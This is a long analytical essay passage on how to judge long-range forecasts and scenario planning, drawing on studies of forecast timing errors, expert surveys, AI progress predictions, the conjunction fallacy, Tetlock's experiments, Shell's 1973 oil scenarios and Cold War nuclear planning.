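The FAA's analysts did better on the method of attack and worse on its likelihood. They had only a few scenarios, so their success is harder to attribute to listing many possibilities, but they judged the right one improbable. That may have been reasonable in 1999, and as with the forecasts of nuclear war, a single outcome cannot show whether it was.

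### Should scenarios put breaks first?

The seven researchers want discontinuity to be central to global scenarios. They argue that societies go through stable periods interrupted by upheavals, and that scenarios without upheavals leave officials unprepared. They also think such scenarios make it harder for the public to imagine large changes for the better. They call for more varied participants, fuller narratives and new kinds of model. Teams could also test existing scenarios by adding shocks, such as a pandemic or the collapse of the internet.

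They single out for praise the Global Scenario Group's global scenarios from the 1990s. That set included a collapse into chaos or authoritarian rule, a deep change of values, and futures in which existing institutions survived. Paul Raskin, one of the seven, helped to write it, so he is partly praising his own work.

Their case is strongest against sets of scenarios that contain no break, like most of the 20 security studies that the Hart-Rudman staff examined. They go too far when they call continuity "arguably the least plausible" future. If there are 20 possible breaks, each with an independent 5% chance of happening within 25 years, the chance that none of them happens is 36%. A planner who assumes continuity would then be wrong 64% of the time, compared with 95% for one who predicts a particular break. The National Intelligence Council made the mistake of predicting a particular break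 when it expected North Korea to be transformed.

Some periods also contain far more upheaval than others. Charles Boyd, executive director of the United States Commission on National Security/21st Century, pointed out in his preface that someone looking ahead from 1956 to 1981 would have done best to assume that the world would stay much as it was. The same assumption would have been hopeless in 1925, with a depression, a world war and nuclear weapons all to come by 1950. He thought the skill lay in knowing which method suited the time. But he gave no test for this, and planners in 1925 and 1956 did not know which kind of quarter-century they were entering.

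A planner cannot decide what to do from a long list of possible breaks alone. The seven researchers think that rich scenario work should avoid probabilities, whereas Morgan and Keith (2008), in a paper summarised by the European Environment Agency, argue that a handful of energy scenarios without probabilities is not a useful basis for climate policy. A simple example supports Morgan and Keith. If a stockpile of medical supplies costs £10 million a year and would prevent £1 billion of losses in a severe pandemic, it is worth buying if the chance of such a pandemic is above 1% a year. To decide, the health ministry needs an estimate of that chance, which a list that merely includes "pandemic" does not provide.

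The ministry needs only a reason to think that the chance is above or below 1%. A list of breaks can help if it includes rough probabilities, because one precaution may be useful in several of them. If the same supplies would also save as much after an earthquake or a chemical attack, and each of the three disasters has a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, the combined chance is about 1.5%. The stockpile is then worth its cost, although none of the three disasters would justify it alone.

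Even a single word such as "likely" can be enough to justify a precaution. If it means at least a 50% chance over 25 years, the Hart-Rudman Commission's warning implied a risk of at least 2.7% a year. Any precaution worth its cost at a 1% annual risk would have been worth taking in 1999, provided that it worked against hijackings as well as biological attacks.

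## Timing: right developments with wrong dates

In an essay, Andrei Amalrik predicted that the Soviet Union would break up by 1984, but it lasted until 1991. A reviewer who checks only whether the country had broken up by 1984 would grade his forecast the same as a forecast of something that never happened. A forecast date can be too early, as Amalrik's was, or too late, and a range of dates can be too narrow. A hit rate at a fixed date doesn't distinguish these timing errors from each other or from being wrong about the development itself.

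Four hypothetical forecasts, each dated 2010, illustrate this. Three are about driverless taxis. The American company Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020.

| Forecast | What went wrong | Had it happened by the forecast date? |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 2015 | Five years too early | No |
| Driverless taxis in 2035 | Fifteen years too late | Yes |
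| Driverless taxis between 2016 and 2018 | Range too narrow | No |
| Human hibernation in 2015 | It had still not arrived by 2025 | No |

The only forecast that passes has the largest known timing error, measured in years. A reviewer could instead require the event to happen within a few years of the forecast date, before or after. All four forecasts would then fail, and the hit rate of zero would hide that three of them were about something that happened.

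The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its forecasts for the following twelve months on its *Predictions* page. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later it marked the prediction as a miss, though it has since come true. The page's stated reason for the strict deadline is that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The deadline is a fair test for an investor who had to act within the year, but it makes the forecaster's understanding of the technology look worse than it was.

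### Military technology for 2020

One of the highest scores for long-range forecasts comes from a study that tested only whether predicted developments had arrived by a deadline. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five 1990s sources: a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, a magazine article, a US Army project and a thriller by an army intelligence officer.

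Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only the subjects they knew. The mean score was 0.76. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. Where the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable graders.

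Under this rule, a weapon that went on sale in 2001 fully confirms a forecast about 2020, so the score doesn't show when a forecast's date was too late. The study also came out in 2018, so it scored the forecasts slightly early. Kott and Perconti rewrote cautious statements, such as that a technology was possible if research went well, as flat claims that it would be available. The resulting list contains contradictory forecasts. O'Hanlon said that aircraft would not carry laser weapons by 2020, but two other sources said that lasers on aircraft would be able to shoot down other aircraft.

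Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had made significant progress and were still attracting investment. This is a much easier test, and Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation might come close to passing it, since space agencies have paid for studies of the idea. Some of the 89% may also have passed only because the US Army kept funding what its planners had asked for in the 1990s.

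The difference between fields is more informative, because the same graders applied the same rule to both. Forecasts about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious. They also note that they did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had forecast, which can be the most dangerous misses for an army.

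### Measuring the error in years

To separate early dates from late ones, a reviewer has to find out when each event happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this for the Pentagon in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the first round of that work covered 310 forecasts and a 2012 extension covered 1,055. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then applied the same method to forecasts at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned this study, which covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology.

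Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*, and could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. Amalrik's forecast would have counted as wrong, because 30% of his 14-year horizon is only about four years.

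By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) were right. In Mullins's tables, 84 of the 283 misses came true at the wrong time. The statistical analysis left out another 12, whose dates were off by more than 23 years. The other 187 have no recorded date of arrival, in most cases presumably because the event had not happened. The team also did not look for a date when a forecast that something would stay the same had failed. So even counting the 12 left out, only about a third of the misses (96 of 283) were right developments with wrong dates.

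Forecast dates for events that did happen were off by about six years on average. The events came about a year earlier than forecast on average, but errors in both directions were common. Fye and colleagues likewise found that technology forecasters were as likely to give dates that were too late as too early.

The grading rule explains part of the gap between Mullins's 35% and Kott and Perconti's 0.76, but probably not all of it. Counting every event that eventually happened as a success, however late, would raise Mullins's figure to only 57%.

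### Horizon, method and field

The two studies that used the 30% rule differ on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that they are, and Kott and Perconti give that study's accuracy rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Mullins found almost no difference, with rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that.

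Mullins's hit rate was flat across horizons, but the dating errors probably grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, because the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Fye and colleagues used the same growing allowance and still found a sharp fall in the hit rate, perhaps because they studied only technology. They also removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their results don't show what happens at the horizons of most of Mullins's forecasts.

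Mullins found that forecasts based on trends in numerical data were right 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and games, and 16% for expert opinion. Fye and colleagues had also found numerical methods most accurate, but experts made the most forecasts that eventually came true. This suggested that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, while numerical methods are better for predicting when.

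That division of labour doesn't appear in Mullins's data. Among the 423 forecasts, two thirds of those based on numerical trends have a date of arrival, compared with one third of those from experts. But all except one of the expert forecasts came from a single survey about possible breakthroughs, whereas half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population. Population is easier to forecast than breakthroughs, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

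The same problem affects the comparison of fields. Only 18% of Mullins's economic forecasts were right, clearly fewer than in any other field. The figure was 37% for technology and 41% for population. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and games, so it is hard to tell whether the economy is unusually unpredictable or the methods were poor.

### Did the forecasters beat a guess?

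Mullins concluded that every method did better than an uninformed guess. The guesser picks a horizon at random, from 1 to 36 years, and the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast counts as right if the event happens within three years of the target year. That is a seven-year window, so the guess is right 7/59 of the time, or 12%. For a thirty-year forecast, the window is 19 years and the chance is 32%. The average over all 36 horizons is 21%.

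Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, doubted both this baseline and the similar one that Fye and colleagues used. His doubts are reasonable, partly because the average includes horizons of one to nine years, which the study itself excluded. If horizons are spread evenly, the same formula gives the guesser about 31% for forecasts more than 20 years ahead. The real forecasters scored 37% at that range, only six points better, while at ten years they beat the guesser by 34% to 12%. By Mullins's own formula, then, most of the forecasters' advantage disappears at long horizons, although their hit rate barely changes.

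The statistical test was also one-sided and could show only that a method was worse than guessing. Mullins treated a failure to show this as evidence that the method was better. The study lists experts among the methods that beat a guess, even though they scored 17% in this part of the analysis, below the guesser's 21%.

Muehlhauser also objects that the study treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year. This suits inventions but can be absurd for quantities. For one 1967 forecast about population in 2000, the researchers found that the condition had already been met in 1965 and recorded an error of 35 years. Conversely, the 1980 forecast of world population that was 4% too high would pass easily, because the world reached that number within about three years of the target date. The same percentage error in a quantity that changes more slowly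 would be a larger error in years.

### Asking experts for dates

Nearly all the expert forecasts Mullins assessed came from a survey, the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Mullins judged 11 of 61 forecasts from the report to be right.

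Some forecasts were hard to interpret because they seemed to have come true already. The experts expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team suspected it had misunderstood the experts in such cases.

Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the statistical analysis have a date of arrival. The average error for those 19 was ten years, and the events happened about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. This isn't enough to conclude that RAND's experts were too cautious overall, because the other 39 forecasts have no arrival date to compare.

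The other 39 forecasts reverse that conclusion. Nearly all of them were for 2000 or earlier, so if the events had still not happened by 2018, the dates were at least 18 years too early. If each of these counts as an 18-year error, the dates in all 58 forecasts were on average about ten years too early, and the true average error must be larger. Any average over only the events that have happened leaves out the forecasters' most optimistic dates, so it makes them look more cautious than they were.

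Later gradings of expert surveys were more favorable. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981 forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts, or 72%, had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill at predicting whether developments will happen, but it is little evidence of skill at predicting when.

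TechCast, a forecasting project run by William Halal, asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Halal reported that for ten-year horizons the average error was between three years in one direction and one year in the other. He was assessing his own project, and expert opinion apparently helped determine whether each technology had reached 30%. Still, the reported accuracy is much better than the RAND survey's, perhaps partly because a technology has usually left the laboratory before anyone asks about its market share.

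### Dates for artificial intelligence

Early AI researchers expected advances far too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost three decades after their deadline.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever that was, and experts' dates looked much like non-experts'. A predicted date that keeps moving back is a reason to distrust the method behind it, but it doesn't show that the next date will also be too early.

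Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating how fast progress would be. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

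| Who | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
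| Superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers | AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers about problems like the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The median forecast was for 30 years ahead, which was about 28 years too late. Todd had given the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

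He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to expect benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when low scores were closer to growing by a fixed multiple. A score that has just gone from 2% to 4% reaches 12% after four more steps if it gains two points each time, but 64% if it doubles each time.

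Todd's result depends partly on his having done the scoring in October 2026, when a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. This exaggerates how often forecasters underestimated progress, which is the opposite of the problem with the RAND survey. The misses on maths and programming are too large for this to explain fully. But most of the questions measure the same surge in ability over the same 18 months, so they are weak evidence of a lasting bias.

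Other forecasters of the same period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test (88% against 81%). They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

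The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, gives the opposite picture to Todd's. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are too few to establish a hit rate, and the sample is probably skewed towards early dates, because predictions that something will take longer than expected rarely become famous.

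### Too early or too late?

The direction of error varied across these fields. RAND's experts predicted events too early, counting those that never happened, and so did the pioneers of AI. The AI researchers of 2024 expected advances in mathematics much later than they came. Even within AI over the same two years, forecasts of test scores and revenue tended to be too low, while the most prominent claims about jobs and superhuman intelligence were overstated.

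Whether forecasts turn out too early or too late seems to depend heavily on which ones a reviewer collects. Lists of possible breakthroughs include many that never happen, which makes forecasters look hasty. Questions about a quantity that is already rising don't have this problem, and if the rise speeds up, almost all forecasters will give dates that are too late. Adding ten years to every expert's date, for example, would have improved many of the RAND forecasts but made the 2054 estimate worse.

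Widening the range of dates is safer than shifting it, but no range can cover an event that never happens. In Mullins's sample, 44% of the forecasts had no recorded date of arrival, even though the latest target dates had passed years before. If most of those events had not happened, forecasters who gave only an earliest and a latest year could not have been right 80% of the time, however wide the range. They would also have had to estimate the probability that the event would not happen at all.

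## How scenarios affect the judgement of those who use them

Whether a scenario helps or misleads its readers depends on more than how much of it comes true. Two of Hulme and Dessai's three tests, on decisions and learning, allow for this. Psychologists have tested whether scenarios improve judgement by comparing people's estimates with and without them, and other researchers have looked at how organisations that use them perform.

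### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

A flood that drowns 1,000 people is at least as likely as an earthquake that causes such a flood, because an earthquake is only one way the flood could happen. People who judge the more detailed story more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results the following year. Most of the participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension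 together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to ask how likely it is that both will happen. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leading to a break in relations. The chance of both is 0.2%, but forecasters who have just considered the 10% may not adjust far enough down from it.

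Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps the first group had not thought of Poland, and the idea of an invasion gave the second group good reason for a higher estimate. In that case, the detailed scenario improved people's judgement, and the first group's average of 0.14% was too low.

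That explanation cannot account for another of their experiments, in which students saw both statements side by side. The students had to say whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. In another group, asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the same mistake, so the apparent link between the two details seems to have caused much of the error.

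The essay *Burdensome Details* suggests two habits that might have helped the forecasters in Istanbul. Being wary of the word "and" would have lowered their estimate for the detailed version, and thinking of other reasons why the superpowers might break off relations would have raised their estimate for the simple one.

### The probability of a path and of its outcome

A long scenario comes true only if every step in it happens. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step convincing may not notice that there is an 89% chance that at least one of them won't happen.

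| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The condition "given the earlier ones" matters because steps often share a cause. Suppose a single event with an 80% chance would bring about all ten steps, and none of them could happen without it. Each step is then 80% likely, and so is the whole path. Multiplying the ten separate probabilities would wrongly give 11%.

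Even if the 11% is correct, it is the probability of one path, and other paths may lead to the same outcome. If the outcome still has a 40% chance of happening when the scenario fails at some step, its total probability is 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.4, or about 46%. The probability of the outcome is therefore at least 11%, and exactly 11% only if every path to it requires all ten steps. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a long story's steps to show that its ending is unlikely also has to show that the steps are necessary. The war with China in Amalrik's scenario was not necessary, since the Soviet Union broke up without it.

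Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios tend to underestimate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a plan, and to favour equally probable outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as its success. Tetlock's experiments suggest that trying to correct this by listing the other paths and adding up their probabilities can produce a large error in the other direction.

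### What happens when experts work through scenarios

Consultants often recommend scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had experts on politics work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to Econlib (2006). The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock argues that the stories are so vivid that "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

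LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review with the same title as the book, that the effect was stronger for specialists than for other well-informed people, and for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It was also stronger for "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they took strange possibilities more seriously than "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea.

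When the experts learned that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes tended to keep the proportions they had arrived at during the exercise. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and a 25% chance that it breaks up. After considering four ways it might break up, she gives each of them 22% but lowers the chance that it stays together only to 70%. The total is 158%. If she keeps these proportions and scales the total down to 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 56%, more than twice her first estimate.

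The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that Tetlock co-led, later taught some of its forecasters to develop scenarios. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Following that rule would have prevented the 158% total, but the expert in the example could still have ended up with 56%.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reported experiments that were more favourable to scenarios. Business students estimated ranges for quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. This was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow.

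The same tendency could have caused both results, even though they seem to conflict. Imagining an unusual outcome makes it seem more likely. People giving a range will then widen it, which helps if it was too narrow, but people giving probabilities for separate events will raise each one, which makes the forecasts worse if the probabilities were already high enough. Tetlock's experts generally overestimated the chance of change even without scenarios. Schoemaker thought that scenarios help by using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. The two errors cancel out only if they are about the same size, and the person running an exercise rarely knows how large either is.

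Schoemaker's experiments also had no control group, so his students may have widened their ranges because they had thought about the questions for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use one in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. Their psychology students made forecasts five decades ahead for quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Schoemaker's result. A student who has read several scenarios about Chicago may see more ways the murder rate could change, yet trust her best guess more because she feels better informed.

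Asking people to consider every possible outcome can make them more overconfident. In ten studies, Hu and Simmons (2019) had people predict the results of sports games or other people's preferences, and asked some of them to say how likely every possible outcome was. The researchers expected this to reduce overconfidence, but it usually increased it, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. The questions were short-term and didn't involve stories, so these studies are only indirect evidence about scenarios.

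### Experts with real decisions to make

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reported that all the experiments on scenario planning they found in the literature had used students. They therefore ran their own at three workshops for American transport agencies, where experts from business and government assessed possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario at random, while making sure every group had a similar mix of organisations. The experts spent the morning on their own scenario and saw the others in the afternoon.

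Participants' average confidence barely changed over the day. At the second workshop, it was 81.1% before the exercise and 81.4% afterwards, although about 70% of individual judgements changed.

The results from the morning are more worrying, because the experts' advice on 30-year investments depended partly on which scenario they had been randomly assigned. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable to it 63% of the time, compared with 47% across all investments. When they changed their minds about one that was wasteful in their scenario, they became less favourable 69% of the time. Judgements that experts had been certain about beforehand changed about half as often as the rest.

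Studying several scenarios seems to have had a more useful effect. At the third workshop, experts chose between strategies that ranged from committing money to specific projects to setting it aside for later decisions. The share who chose the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% after they considered all the scenarios. This workshop had no control group either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The result is still some evidence that a set of scenarios can make experts more cautious about irreversible commitments, whether or not any of the scenarios comes true.

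Showing people several scenarios can introduce errors into their judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming either a best-case or a worst-case scenario. Their forecasts under one scenario depended on whether they had also seen the opposite one. Seeing the opposite scenario should have made no difference, because the two describe separate possible worlds.

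### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Morgan and Keith used this kind of psychological research to argue against energy scenarios without probabilities. They argued that detail makes a story seem more likely and makes it harder for readers to think of other ways the same outcome could come about. A set of scenarios meant to broaden people's view of the future may therefore narrow it. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to produce projections with probabilities, designed for the needs of particular decision-makers.

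Practitioners leave probabilities out for a different reason. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) describes the aim as preparing for "multiple plausible futures, not just the one we expect to happen". Managers who hear that one scenario has a 60% chance may plan for that one and ignore the others. They may also mistake a guess for a measured risk. And a detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so its probability is of little use to a manager.

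The last point is an argument for giving probabilities to broad outcomes, such as an oil price above $100, rather than to whole stories. The first point describes a real danger, but leaving out probabilities does not remove it. Dutch policymakers treated the middle traffic scenario as the truth although nobody had told them it was the most likely. Readers who are given no probabilities will probably form their own, and the conjunction experiments suggest that they will give too much weight to detail. The practitioners' case is strongest for a company's own planning, where Parson accepts it.

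Robust decision making, a method from RAND, avoids part of the dispute. Analysts use a computer model to test a policy in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and only then ask how likely those conditions are. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes an early study that used 1,611 futures to look for ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions while the economy grew. A carbon tax was always better than no tax. Subsidies for low-carbon technology were also worthwhile, except when climate change did little damage and new technology spread easily. A government deciding on the subsidies therefore needed to judge only how likely that combination was. The result still depends on the model, which may leave out something important.

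### Shell and the oil crisis of 1973

By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues trace this interest to Shell's successful response to the 1973 oil crisis, citing a 1985 article by Wack.

In 1972 Wack's team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's senior managers. In the first, the main oil-producing countries stopped raising output because they already earned more than they could usefully spend, and the price jumped. The team expected this by about the middle of the decade, when the 1971 Tehran price agreement was due to end. In the second, supply kept up with demand, as most managers assumed it would. The team showed that one version of this future required three separate developments so unlikely that Wack called them miracles.

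The second family of scenarios made good use of the fact that a story becomes less likely with each improbable step it requires. The managers had not thought of their own expectations as a story of this kind, and Wack's team made them look at each step.

The price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974. The team had been right about the price and the growing power of the producers, but it had not predicted the Arab–Israeli war or the embargo that set off the crisis, and the crisis came sooner than it had expected. A manager who had prepared for the first family of scenarios would still have been ready for the outcome, even though it came about differently than those scenarios described.

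Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios before the crisis, which is fewer than the popular story suggests. According to Shell's planners, the scenarios helped mostly afterwards, because managers who had already thought about expensive oil understood more quickly what was happening. Refining managers stopped adding capacity and invested in getting more valuable products out of each barrel, while competitors kept building for growth that did not happen.

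Most of the evidence for this comes from people who worked on Shell's scenarios. Besides Wack's, the best-known accounts are by Arie de Geus, Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden, who all held senior planning posts there. Unlike outsiders, they had seen the meetings and knew the managers. But their reputations depended on the method, and Schwartz co-founded a consultancy that sold it. A better test would compare the decision centres that acted on the scenarios with those that ignored them, or Shell's spending on refineries with that of its competitors.

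Shell was also not alone in foreseeing the oil crisis. James Akins, an energy official at the US State Department, published a warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973 titled "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here". Shell's successful prediction is therefore weak evidence for the scenario method. The scenarios could still have been useful, since their main purpose was to change how managers reacted.

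### Do organisations that use scenarios perform better?

The European Environment Agency's review of 52 studies found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about the benefits of scenarios. The few studies that measured effects mostly found some benefit. Only one, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), measured how scenario use related to an organisation's performance. It found that British water supply and IT consulting companies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital.

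Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning, which would produce a correlation even if the planning didn't improve their performance. Suppose that 20 strong firms earn a 15% return, 20 weak firms earn 5%, and scenario planning has no effect on returns. If 12 of the strong firms and four of the weak ones can spare the staff for it, the firms that use scenarios will earn 12.5% on average and the others 8.3%, a difference that a consultant could present as the benefit of the method.

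A later study partly avoids this problem by measuring firms' planning several years before their profits. According to fp21, researchers assessed how much foresight work 70 firms needed and how much they did in 2008, then looked at their profitability in 2015. Foresight includes scenarios and the search for early signs of change. Firms whose efforts matched their needs had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for firms that did one level too little or too much. This doesn't prove that the planning raised profits, because well-run firms may be better both at making money and at judging how much planning they need.

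In the fp21 review, Thomas Scherer found much stronger evidence for training forecasters and for statistical prediction than for foresight. He attributes this partly to a lack of interest in testing among people who work on foresight, and treats the missing evidence as a reason for caution, not as proof that the methods fail. He also warns that some of the researchers work as foresight consultants, which gives them an incentive to find benefits. One team surveyed 66 large firms and reached the circular conclusion that using foresight was associated with using it in strategy work.

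The case studies are mixed. Participants in the US Coast Guard's scenario exercises said that planning in 1998 had helped the service adapt quickly after the September 2001 attacks. But people who had worked on scenarios for New Zealand's health sector in 1997 said twenty years later that their colleagues had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of local farming, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, and 62% said it had led to new behaviour. The researchers doubted whether the behaviour was new and whether the workshop had caused it, and they found no obvious change in policy.

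Some of these failures had little to do with accuracy. The European Environment Agency cites research showing that managers may reject a scenario when it identifies a threat they have no workable way to meet. It also describes workshops at a Californian water agency where managers came to better understand the problems of climate change and changed their views on how to respond. Both cases suggest that it helps to discuss a threat together with possible responses, but changing managers' views in a workshop is only a first step towards better decisions.

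### Useful errors about nuclear war

The historian Matthew Connelly and his student co-authors argued in 2012 that wrong predictions about the Cold War had been valuable. Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) summarises their case. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so officials could learn little about one from history and had to imagine it.

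After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American intelligence analysts tried to estimate when the Soviet Union would be strong enough to launch a surprise attack. The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 alarmed officials, who moved the date much closer. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, put it only eight months away. The attack never came, and scholars who later read the Soviet archives found no plans for one.

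In 1953 President Eisenhower had three teams of experts argue for competing long-term strategies. After listening to them for a day, he largely ruled out starting a preventive war, which many strategists favoured. Under President Kennedy, American officials played out a crisis over Berlin. "It's very hard to get a war started," one of them wrote. They realised they would not be willing to go to war over the city because of the damage the Soviet Union could do.

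Connelly and his co-authors conclude that anticipating the future helped keep the Cold War from becoming a real war, but they concede that it also did harm. The United States built a huge nuclear arsenal, ready to launch at very short notice, to guard against a surprise attack that the Soviet Union was not planning. Military services also used predictions to compete for money. When the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, took charge of nuclear war planning in 1960, its computer simulations showed new weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines. Those results supported the case for more bombers.

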